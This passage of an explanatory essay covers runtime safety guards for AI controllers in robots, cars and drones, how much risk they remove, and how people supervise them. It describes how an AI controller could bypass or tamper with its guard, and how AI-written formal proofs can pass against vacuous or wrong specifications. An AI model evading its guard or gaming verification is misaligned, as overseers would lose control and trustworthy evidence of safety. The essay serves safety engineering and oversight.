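This stops the player from making a second wooden pickaxe. In later runs, an automaton checks each action the planner (GPT-4.1) proposes. If an action breaks a constraint, the planner has to choose another. As in RoboGuard, a learned model writes the constraints and deterministic software enforces them.

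LogicGuard raised the completion rate for simulated household tasks from 47% to 72%. In Minecraft, it reduced the action failure rate from 23% to 4.5%. The household result may partly reflect extra attempts, because the researchers analysed failed tasks and added constraints for up to two rounds.

These results are mostly about competence and efficiency, and the design would need changes before it could protect people. LogicGuard drops a constraint that blocks the planner too many times, so that a bad constraint cannot leave the planner stuck. That is reasonable when the constraint concerns pickaxes, but if engineers treated a ban on driving into people the same way, a planner that kept proposing the collision would eventually be allowed to cause it. LogicGuard also writes constraints only about situations in its records, so a dangerous mistake may have to appear there before LogicGuard can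 forbid it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

### Learning what an action leads to

*From Refusal to Recovery* does without written constraints. Its guard, ReGuard, is a small language model trained in simulation on the consequences of its actions. In the driving tests, it receives a text description of the car and nearby obstacles and learns to estimate

V = max (min ℓ)

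where ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and is negative after a crash. The minimum is the closest the car comes to failure over the whole journey ahead, and the maximum is over all the ways the guard could steer. V is therefore the smallest margin the car would have if the guard did its best from now on. If V is negative, even the best steering cannot prevent failure. Reachability analysis calculates the same quantity from a model of the machine, whereas ReGuard learns it from simulated outcomes.

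ReGuard learns both the safety score and the fallback. The only fixed part is the rule that the fallback takes over if a proposed action's score is zero or below.

The researchers tested how well several guards could steer a simulated car safely to its goal. ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs, and a guard trained with the car's exact position instead of a text description failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum and no training on the task, failed in 59.4%. It might have done better with more reasoning, but a moving car leaves little time for it.

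ReGuard was also overconfident. It rated as safe 44% of the actions after which its fallback failed to rescue the car, so the switching rule would have let those actions through.

Another experiment showed why the check and the fallback need to suit each other. The researchers trained a check to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a separately trained fallback that drove well on its own. The pair did not substantially increase the number of safe journeys, because the check often detected a problem too late for the fallback to steer away.

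Learning from consequences can cover dangers that nobody thought to write down, if the simulator includes them. But a learned score is hard to inspect. An engineer can read RoboGuard's list of constraints and notice that the hammer is missing, but ReGuard produces no such list.

### Robots that never write a plan

Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs small movements of the robot's arm. These robots do not produce a plan that a logic checker could examine, so researchers have applied barrier-function filters to the movements.

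A filter of this kind has to know which objects the arm may touch. To put a bowl on a cabinet, the arm must touch the bowl but avoid a milk carton beside it. AEGIS, the system described in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses learned models for this part. One model identifies the most important obstacle from the instruction and a view of the scene, and another locates it in the camera image. Conventional, deterministic software then uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the obstacle, and corrects any movement that would bring the robot's hand into it.

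In simulation, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task completion also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot was less likely to knock over obstacles and hide the objects it needed.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies it correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Collisions still happened in almost a third of runs, mainly because those assumptions failed. The models sometimes chose the wrong object or misjudged its position. The software also discards the most distant fifth of the obstacle's measured points as likely errors, which can make the obstacle seem smaller than it is. And AEGIS protects only the hand, so other parts of the arm could hit things.

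Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the filter to the wrist and forearm and made it follow a moving obstacle. In simulation, the arm disturbed the obstacle in 65.6% of runs without the filter and 27.3% with it, under a strict measure that counts any movement of more than a millimetre. Actual contact fell from 53.9% of runs to 13.2%. On a real arm, the filter reduced contact from 11 of 16 runs to 3, but completed tasks also fell, from 13 to 11.

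Better perception would have prevented only some of the remaining failures. In one set of simulations, the filter reduced the collision rate from 46.0% to 22.4%. When the researchers gave it the obstacle's exact shape and movement, the rate was still 18.4%. The filter uses an approximate model of how the arm moves and leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. If it cannot find a movement that satisfies all its constraints, it carries out the original command. A Simplex guard would instead switch to a verified fallback. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

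Other filters differ in what information they use and how much they check at once. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its filter with the robot model's own attention, meaning the parts of the input that the model weights most heavily. This saves work, but the guard and the AI controller then share a source of error. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that corrects a whole sequence of predicted movements together. With this filter, a real robot arm went around a bottle and finished its task.

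A filter that prevents collisions can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle directly in the path of a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Without a filter, the arm collided in every run. Adding one eliminated the collisions, but one of the two models tested then completed each task only 5% of the time, and the other 40%. The filter's corrections had moved the arm into positions that were rare in the training examples, where the models performed poorly.

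The researchers then trained the models on examples that reached the goal by various paths. With the filter on, the arm now completed 65% to 90% of runs, still without a collision. The obstacles did not move during these runs, so collisions were easier to prevent than in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests.

The filter was still necessary even with the varied examples. When the researchers switched it off for one of the retrained models in the sponge task, the arm collided in 20% to 35% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% to 65% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

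## How much risk does a guard remove, and how can anyone know?

The filters on robot arms reduced collisions but did not always eliminate them, so anyone who deploys such a machine needs an estimate of the harm that remains. A simple formula gives a first one:

harm rate = rate of unsafe commands × share the guard misses

Suppose an AI controller issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them. If every missed command causes harm, the machine causes harm once per million hours. Without the guard it would do so 1,000 times per million hours. (All figures for this machine are illustrative.)

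The share of unsafe commands a guard misses depends on which ones it receives. RoboGuard let through 2.3% of disguised attacks in its developers' simulations, but 39 of 100 unsafe commands in a competitor's test. A miss rate measured on one set of commands may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Errors the guard shares

Suppose 5% of the unsafe commands come from an error that the guard shares, such as a pedestrian missing from a world model that both it and the AI controller use. The guard misses all of these commands and one in 1,000 of the rest, so the share it misses is

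0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The machine now causes harm about 51 times per million hours instead of once. Even if the guard missed only one in 10,000 of the other commands, the rate would still be just over 50. Reducing the shared errors from 5% to 1% would cut the rate to 11.

The controller and the guard can also fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, such as low sun on a wet road, and each system fails in a tenth of those and never in the others. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. If their failures are independent within the hard situations, the actual joint rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high.

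Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, treat it as well known that engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two pieces of software to find how often both will fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby add that no feasible test could show that two systems fail independently, because testers would have to observe joint failures, which are supposed to be extremely rare. They also warn that a system seems to keep encountering hard cases as it operates in more situations. They accept that a pair of different systems is generally more reliable than one, but it is difficult to work out how much more reliable a particular pair is.

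If the same AI model serves as both controller and guard, the two copies are likely to have the same gaps because they learned from the same examples. An image or instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other. If half of the unsafe commands came from shared errors, the machine would cause harm about 500 times per million hours, so the guard would only halve the risk. A second copy could still catch occasional slips, especially if it had more time or better information. A model from another developer would probably share fewer errors, but it may have learned from much of the same data.

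### What testing can establish

Bloomfield and Rushby calculated that testing for a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 115,000 years. Even if no failure occurred in that time, there would be only an even chance of another billion hours without one. Engineers often want more confidence. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ, so testers who see no failure for that long can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ.

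| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| One per million hours | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Testers could measure how often the AI controller issues an unsafe command, but they would need a large fleet to confirm a harm rate of one per million hours.

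Even a large fleet may not drive enough miles to show that it meets its safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on US roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, and describe a target for self-driving cars of 100 or even 1,000 times better. If Waymo's 270 million driverless miles had included no fatal accident, the same calculation would still only show a rate below about 11 per billion miles, which is close to the human rate.

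Testing the guard separately is a good way to find coding errors, but it can miss errors that the guard shares with the AI controller. To show that the guard misses fewer than one unsafe command in 1,000, testers need to try about 3,000 unsafe commands without a miss. The controller would take three million hours to produce that many, so testers have to invent them. If they pair each invented command with correct sensor data, they never create the situation in which the controller and the guard both overlook a pedestrian. The guard could then pass every test and still miss the 5% of unsafe commands that come from shared errors.

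### What a simple guard changes

Bloomfield and Rushby combine the tenfold reduction in testing that comes from examining a design with a second reduction, which they call bootstrapping. At release, a new system needs only enough evidence to justify its first period of use. If the first few machines will run for a total of 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing can justify that year. The operating record from that year then helps to justify the second. This reasoning depends on understanding the design, so it suits a small conventional guard much better than a large neural network.

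Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a pair of systems of which one is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever make it fail. Applied to a guard, the argument has two cases. If the guard is perfect, it catches every unsafe command. If it is not, engineers can assume the worst, which is that it misses all of them. With p as the probability that the guard is imperfect,

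harm rate ≤ rate of unsafe commands × p

Multiplying the rate of unsafe commands by the chance that the guard is imperfect gives what Zhao and colleagues describe as a conservative bound on the rate of harmful failures. The multiplication is valid because the guard either contains a fault or does not, however hard the situation is. With one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, the bound is one harmful failure per 100,000 hours.

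That limit is an average over two possibilities, a 99% chance that the guard never fails and a 1% chance that it is faulty, perhaps so faulty that it gives no protection. The method also does not reach one failure per billion hours in this example, because p would have to be one in a million, and it is hard to see what examination could justify such confidence. Still, measuring the AI controller for a few months and examining the guard closely enough to justify a value for p is more manageable than running a test for centuries.

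In the formula, "perfect" has to cover more than the code. A guard with flawless software is not perfect if its camera cannot see pedestrians at night. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers first have to show that the safety requirements would keep the machine safe in its actual surroundings. Then they verify that the specification meets those requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any extra code, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. A short program makes the last two tasks much easier. It helps much less with the assumptions about the surroundings, which Bloomfield and Rushby say are often the most error-prone part of the project.

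### Keeping the guard out of the AI controller's reach

Even a perfect guard program gives no protection if the AI controller can slow it down, alter it or bypass it. The strongest separation is to run the guard on a second computer with its own sensors and power supply, but a small drone may not have room for one.

Nesti and colleagues separated the two sections of their pendulum and rover computers with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and gives each one its own share of the hardware. The neural network ran under Linux, which is large and relies on code from many sources, so an attacker has many places to look for a weakness. The guard's section also handled the sensors and motors, so the network could propose a command but could not send it to a motor itself. If engineers left open a second route to the motors, perhaps through a maintenance connection,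 commands could bypass the guard, and its miss rate would no longer be a good measure of the remaining risk.

The guard also needs a fixed limit on its response time. Graphics processors make neural networks faster on average, but their delays vary a lot, and a program that heavily uses shared memory can slow down everything else on the chip. The hypervisor therefore reserves some of the memory's capacity for each section.

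The risk a guard removes also depends on how often it checks. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved safety properties for unmanned aircraft while treating the AI controller as a black box. In one example, a drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. While working on the proof, the researchers found that it required an upper limit on the time between checks. If the follower can fly 10 metres per second faster than the leader, the gap can shrink by 5 metres between checks half a second apart, and the guard has to allow for that distance.

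Separation protects against tampering only if the software that enforces it is sound. seL4, a very small operating system core, is one of the few such programs with a mathematical proof. According to Proofcraft's *News* (2026), the company completed a proof in August 2026 that seL4 isolates applications from one another on 64-bit Arm processors, subject to a list of assumptions. If those assumptions hold, an attack on a less critical application cannot spread to a critical one. In June, Proofcraft had proved the correctness of a version for another type of processor, designed for machines such as cars that run critical and less critical tasks together. These proofs don't help if the guard reads the same faulty map as the AI controller, because the error arrives through a permitted channel.

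Finally, engineers have to decide what happens when the guard fails. Commonly, the guard sends a regular signal to a separate circuit, which brings the machine to a safe state if the signal stops. Failures that give no sign are more dangerous. Suppose the guard fails this way once per 10,000 hours, and technicians test it every 100 hours. Each failure will last 50 hours on average before a test finds it, so the guard will be out of action 0.5% of the time. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, this adds five harmful failures per million hours to the one per million that a working guard misses.

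### What the standards require

Three standards are particularly relevant, and ASTM F3269 is the closest to the designs described here. Its 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft more generally. It describes how an aircraft can use a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify, such as an AI controller, if a verified guard can switch to a verified fallback. Slagel and colleagues note that NASA has also published guidance on runtime assurance.

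IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function needed no more than once a year, the level limits how often it may fail when needed, from less than one time in 10 at level 1 to less than one in 10,000 at level 4. For a function needed more often, the level limits dangerous failures per hour, from less than one in 100,000 hours at level 1 to less than one in 100 million at level 4. The guard in the example would face an unsafe command about nine times a year, so the hourly limits would apply. These limits mainly concern random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods, which are stricter at higher levels.

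The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which predates current AI, lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, discusses both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. It offers guidance but sets no requirements.

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants, such as refineries and chemical works. Plants normally keep the safety system separate from the ordinary control system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. An AI controller would usually belong to the ordinary control system, and the standard lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from that system. In the water plant, a separate safety system with its own chlorine sensor could shut off the pumps even if the AI controller's sensor were faulty.

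### Proofs are getting cheaper

Formal verification, which proves mathematically what a program does for every possible input, used to take too much work for most guards. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

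EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs for 239 points at which a test program feeds data into a library. They show that, on a mathematical model of the computer, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. A conventional proof checker verified the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. Similar proofs for guards are probably within reach, since a simple guard can be much shorter than many software libraries.

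However, a guard whose software never crashes can still let a vehicle drive into a wall. To prove something more useful, engineers have to specify what the guard should do, and the specification may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications have become the bottleneck now that AI can write proofs. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their examples are persuasive. In one, a researcher gave an AI system the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system translated the claim into formal language but restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the formal version of the false claim can be proved.

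Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much such proofs establish. They used Claude to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs and ran it on a set of simple coding tasks. The proof checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones guaranteed a result defined in the separate specification, and 94.7% guaranteed no particular result. For most programs, the checker had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. The share of meaningful proofs may be higher than 1.9%, because a program can include a useful guarantee without referring to the specification.

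Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires the link to a specification. On two other sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification can cause this. If the task is to find the largest number in a list and the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that always returns zero satisfies it.

Experts make similar mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. In commercial software, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a cryptographic library whose formal specification had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. Symbolic Software was in a dispute with the library's maker,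 so its account is not neutral. A complete proof against such a specification would only show that the code computes the wrong function.

Engineers might prove that the water plant's guard never accepts a dose that would raise the predicted concentration above 4 mg/L. But the prediction starts from the sensor's reading, so if the sensor stuck, the AI controller could poison the tank and the proof would still hold. A guard that rejected every dose would also satisfy the specification. As one remedy, Vempaty and colleagues discuss testing the specification itself by giving it outcomes that people know to be wrong and checking whether it rejects them. For this guard, those outcomes should include tanks whose true concentration differs from the sensor's reading.

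### The cost of false interventions

A guard that intervenes when nothing is wrong can cause harm of its own, so the full calculation needs a second term:

harm rate = (unsafe commands × share missed) + (false interventions × chance that one causes harm)

Suppose the guard checks ten commands a second and wrongly rejects one in a million. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it intervenes falsely about 36 times per 1,000 hours. If the AI controller issues one unsafe command in that time and the guard catches it, about 97% of the guard's interventions are false.

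If the machine is a car and one in 10,000 false brakings leads to a rear-end collision, false interventions cause 3.6 harmful failures per million hours. Adding the one harmful failure that the guard misses gives 4.6, which is still far better than 1,000 without a guard. If engineers then make the guard stricter, halving the share of unsafe commands it misses but doubling its false interventions, the total rises to 0.5 + 7.2 = 7.7. The car is then more dangerous than it was with the original guard, even though the stricter one catches more unsafe commands.

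Machines can also cause harm without a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services in San Francisco. A car that stops in the road whenever it is unsure may keep its passengers safe but still delay an ambulance. False interventions also prevent useful work, and the most cautious filters can stop a machine from reaching most of its goals.

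People may respond by switching the guard off. If operators switch it off for 1% of the machine's hours, the unsafe commands that go unchecked cause ten harmful failures per million hours. That is ten times as many as a guard with no shared errors would miss if it were always on. A less sensitive guard that operators leave on can therefore protect people better than a stricter one they switch off. The designers of Auto GCAS accepted this tradeoff when they made it intervene so late.

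## Why are people poor at watching a reliable machine?

A machine may have a human supervisor as well as a guard, in the hope that the supervisor will catch what the guard misses. A supervisor who caught nine in ten of those missed hazards would cut the remaining harm to a tenth. Experiments suggest that people catch far fewer when the machine hardly ever fails, for four reasons:

- People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch.
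- They check a machine less as its record of good behaviour grows, which researchers call complacency.
- They accept the machine's judgement in place of their own, an error called automation bias.
- They lose skill, and lose track of the situation, while something else is in control.

A supervisor can have some of these problems without the others. Someone ten minutes into a shift may still be alert but trust the machine too much or have forgotten how to run it by hand.

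### Two hours in front of a clock

In 1943, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, describes how he recreated the job in a laboratory. People spent two hours watching a clock hand move in steps against a blank white background, looking for occasional double steps. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double steps every half hour. The hand moved once a second, so roughly one step in 150 was a double.

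Mackworth published the results in 1948. Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, shows similar curves from three laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or a telephone call reduced or removed the decline in detection, but urging people to be especially attentive did not. Laziness is therefore an unlikely explanation. Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets the longer they watch.

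In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants spent 40 minutes watching the road for hazards in a simulated automated car. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they also reacted more slowly. They found the task demanding and stressful, even though the car did all the driving.

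The researchers then ran a similar test with 60 drivers, whose accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, Electronics360 reports. The car drove itself through fog and passed another car at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in 20 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Detection fell after the first ten minutes and then levelled off. Detection was worse when the cars came more often or when drivers could not predict which side the cars would be on.

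Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) quotes Greenlee as saying that the research "clearly shows" that drivers do not stay alert and ready to take over, which overstates the result. The experiments show that the decline also occurs in a task that looks like driving. They do not measure how many hazards a driver would miss on a real journey, because each car was visible for only a third of a second and up to 30 appeared each minute, which does not happen on a real road.

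### What a clean record does to trust

Mackworth's watchers saw a signal every few minutes, but the supervisor of a good AI controller may wait weeks for one and has good reason to think the machine is working.

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested whether people notice when automation fails only once. In a 30-minute flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engines. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Participants were also worse at noticing engine trouble when the automation was supposed to deal with it than when they handled it manually.

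Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust in the automation fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who did not.

That last result shows how complacency can reinforce itself. Paying less attention to a machine with a good record is partly reasonable, because a fault in the next minute is unlikely and the supervisor may have other work to do. But supervisors unknowingly count every failure they miss as a success, so the less they check, the more reliable the machine seems, until a failure causes harm that nobody can overlook.

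However, trust does not always grow with time. For *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked enemy tanks in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had to confirm or change the recommendation. Friendly tanks looked almost the same as enemy tanks.

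The software's recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group of students and 86.7% for the other. The researchers chose these figures because earlier studies had found that automation less than about 70% reliable tends to be worse than no automation. The students' accuracy fell over the two hours, especially in the 60% group. On this task, they also agreed with the software less often as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more.

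Even the better version was wrong in more than one of eight recommendations, so the students had plenty of reasons to doubt it. Complacency is a greater danger with a machine that seems never to fail.

### Taking the machine's word for it

A supervisor can look carefully and still accept the machine's output when it is wrong. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested 96 people who each watched three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they had more work.

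A likely reason for the difference is that an alarm gives people something to check, whereas when the automation misses a problem, they have to find it unprompted. Similarly, someone backing up a guard would feel it brake for no reason, but nothing would draw their attention to a dangerous command it let through. Supervisors are therefore likely to be better at noticing false interventions than missed hazards, even though missed hazards are usually what they are there to catch.

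Participants also divided their attention about equally among the three displays and caught failures about equally well on each. They seem to have trusted the system as a whole instead of judging each display separately. Someone supervising a fleet of robots may likewise fail to give the least reliable robot extra attention.

Supervisors can keep deferring to a machine even when they can see the danger. On a Swedish test track, Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another vehicle by itself, almost faultlessly, for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a bag of rubbish in the lane, about three seconds ahead. In the versions of the test where the car would not brake for the obstacle, 21 of 76 drivers hit it while looking at it. All of them had been told to supervise the car, and some had attended a class on its limitations. The drivers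 who crashed had not understood that they needed to act, so measuring where they were looking would not have revealed the problem.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known explanation of why automation leaves people with such a difficult job comes from the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies to any machine that relies on a person to take over. It runs roughly as follows:

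1. Designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate what they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also have to watch the automation.
2. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
3. Skills fade without practice, and automation takes the practice away. An operator who was once an expert may overcorrect and send the plant swinging back and forth around its target.
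4. Good decisions require an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.
5. People cannot watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working.
6. A computer can take more into account than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose judgement should win when they disagree.

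Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the system could do. This problem gets worse as the automation improves, because operators get even less practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

The third and fourth premises are the strongest. *Thoughts in flight*, a paper on airline pilots, cites experiments in which pilots using a lot of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation, or did not know where they were. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

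Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose one of the water plant's dosing pumps gradually weakens, and the AI controller compensates by setting larger doses. The chlorine level stays on target, so the plant seems to be working normally until the pump can no longer keep up. The supervisor then has to take over when the chlorine level is already falling, with no recent experience of dosing by hand.

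The fifth premise is overstated. Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour, but participants in such experiments still caught half or more of the signals after an hour or two. That rate would be far too low for a safety system.

The sixth premise is true of a computer's reasoning but not always of its results. A passenger can see that a car is heading for a wall without following its calculations. Bainbridge accepts that operators can judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall. But they can't do this if the result is invisible, like chlorine in a tank, or if they see it too late.

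*Ironies of Automation* points out that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and criticises engineers for treating human variability as a fault to eliminate. Procedures and automation never fit every situation, and according to the paper, few of them would work without people who adapt. This is compatible with Bainbridge's view, since people who adapt well may still be poor at monitoring a reliable machine.

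### One warranted intervention in 126

Even a supervisor who never tires faces a problem of arithmetic. Suppose an AI controller makes one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 actions. The supervisor checks every action, catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly objects to 1% of the safe actions. A million actions would turn out like this:

| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
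| 100 dangerous actions | 80 | 20 |
| 999,900 safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The supervisor intervenes 10,079 times, but only 80 of those interventions are warranted, or about one in 126. In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous actions the supervisor catches and f the share of safe actions the supervisor wrongly stops, then

share of interventions warranted = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

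Even a careful supervisor who wrongly stops only 1% of safe actions will intervene mostly when there is no danger, because safe actions are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the dangerous ones. For half of the interventions to be warranted, the supervisor could wrongly stop only one safe action in about 12,500.

Improving the AI controller makes an even larger share of the supervisor's interventions unnecessary. If the controller makes one mistake in 100,000 actions and the supervisor's accuracy stays the same, only one intervention in about 1,250 is warranted. The machine is safer, but the supervisor has even less reason to trust any particular suspicion.

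Acting on every suspicion may still be right. With one warranted intervention for every 125 false ones, stepping in is worthwhile if a missed hazard does more than 125 times as much harm as a false intervention. That is easily true of a robot that might crush someone, if stopping it unnecessarily loses only a few seconds of work, but it may not be true of a chemical plant where each unnecessary shutdown loses a day's production and carries its own risks.

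Supervisors learn from experience, however, and in 125 out of 126 interventions the machine turns out to have been right. Each of those times, they have stopped the work for nothing and may have to explain why to a manager. Even the one warranted intervention may look unnecessary afterwards, as a guard's intervention can. Supervisors will probably start waiting for stronger signs of trouble before acting.

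### Do tired watchers see less, or act less?

That kind of caution may explain much of the vigilance decrement. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have argued about whether people who miss more signals have become worse at telling them apart from everything else or have started to demand more evidence before responding.

They separate the two with signal detection theory. In this theory, every event gives the watcher some evidence that something is wrong. Dangerous events give more on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the watcher has to choose a threshold and respond only to evidence above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width,

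d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. (A false alarm here is what a supervisor would call a false intervention.) For the supervisor who catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly stops 1% of safe actions, d′ is 0.84 + 2.33, or 3.17.

Suppose detection falls from 80% to 53%. If false alarms also fall from 1% to 0.1%, d′ is still 3.17 and the supervisor has only raised the threshold. If false alarms stay at 1%, d′ has dropped to about 2.4, which means the supervisor has become less sensitive. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so only the false-alarm rate distinguishes them.

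One reason people raise the threshold is that faults are rare. At the start of a watch, people often expect more signals than there are, and then respond less until they respond about as often as signals occur. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1978 analysis by the psychologist A. Craig, who found strong support for this idea in 30 published studies. If the supervisor in the example cut interventions from 10,079 to 100, to match the 100 real mistakes, d′ would stay the same but detection would fall from 80% to about 26%.

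Early experiments gave conflicting answers. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the threshold rose while sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* describes experiments in which sensitivity fell as people watched for a brief pause in a moving clock hand. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many with slower and simpler tasks.

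In 2016, David Thomson and two colleagues argued that many of these losses of sensitivity were not real. Most people in vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms. If someone makes none in the first ten minutes, the number cannot fall, so a higher threshold for responding reduces only the detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included some tempting wrong answers, such as animals without four legs. When they compared the correct words with only these tempting ones, they found that the threshold had risen but sensitivity had not fallen.

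Other researchers objected to their reasoning and methods. A newer technique varies the strength of the signals, which also reveals lapses, when the person is not attending at all. Its first use, in 2021, found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies with the same technique found robust evidence only for the higher threshold and the lapses. The 60-driver experiment also fits a higher threshold, because false alarms fell along with detections.

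Neither of the two 2025 reviews chooses one explanation over the others. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but says it is unwarranted to reject such losses in every task. It predicts that no single explanation will cover all the findings. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also finds no unified theory, and no firm account of what determines how large the decline will be or how fast it comes.

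The answer affects what might help a supervisor. A supervisor who notices a hazard but hesitates may need a different rule about when to act, but such a rule would not help one whose mind was elsewhere.

### Do skilled professionals do better?

Most of these experiments used volunteers, often students, doing one dull task for an hour or two. Critics have long pointed out that real watchkeepers get breaks and have other things to do. Wohleber and colleagues mention a drone simulation in which the decline disappeared when participants could destroy each threat they detected with a mouse. Joel Warm, a leading vigilance researcher, took the opposite view, that automation is increasingly turning real jobs into the kind of passive watching that people do poorly in the laboratory.

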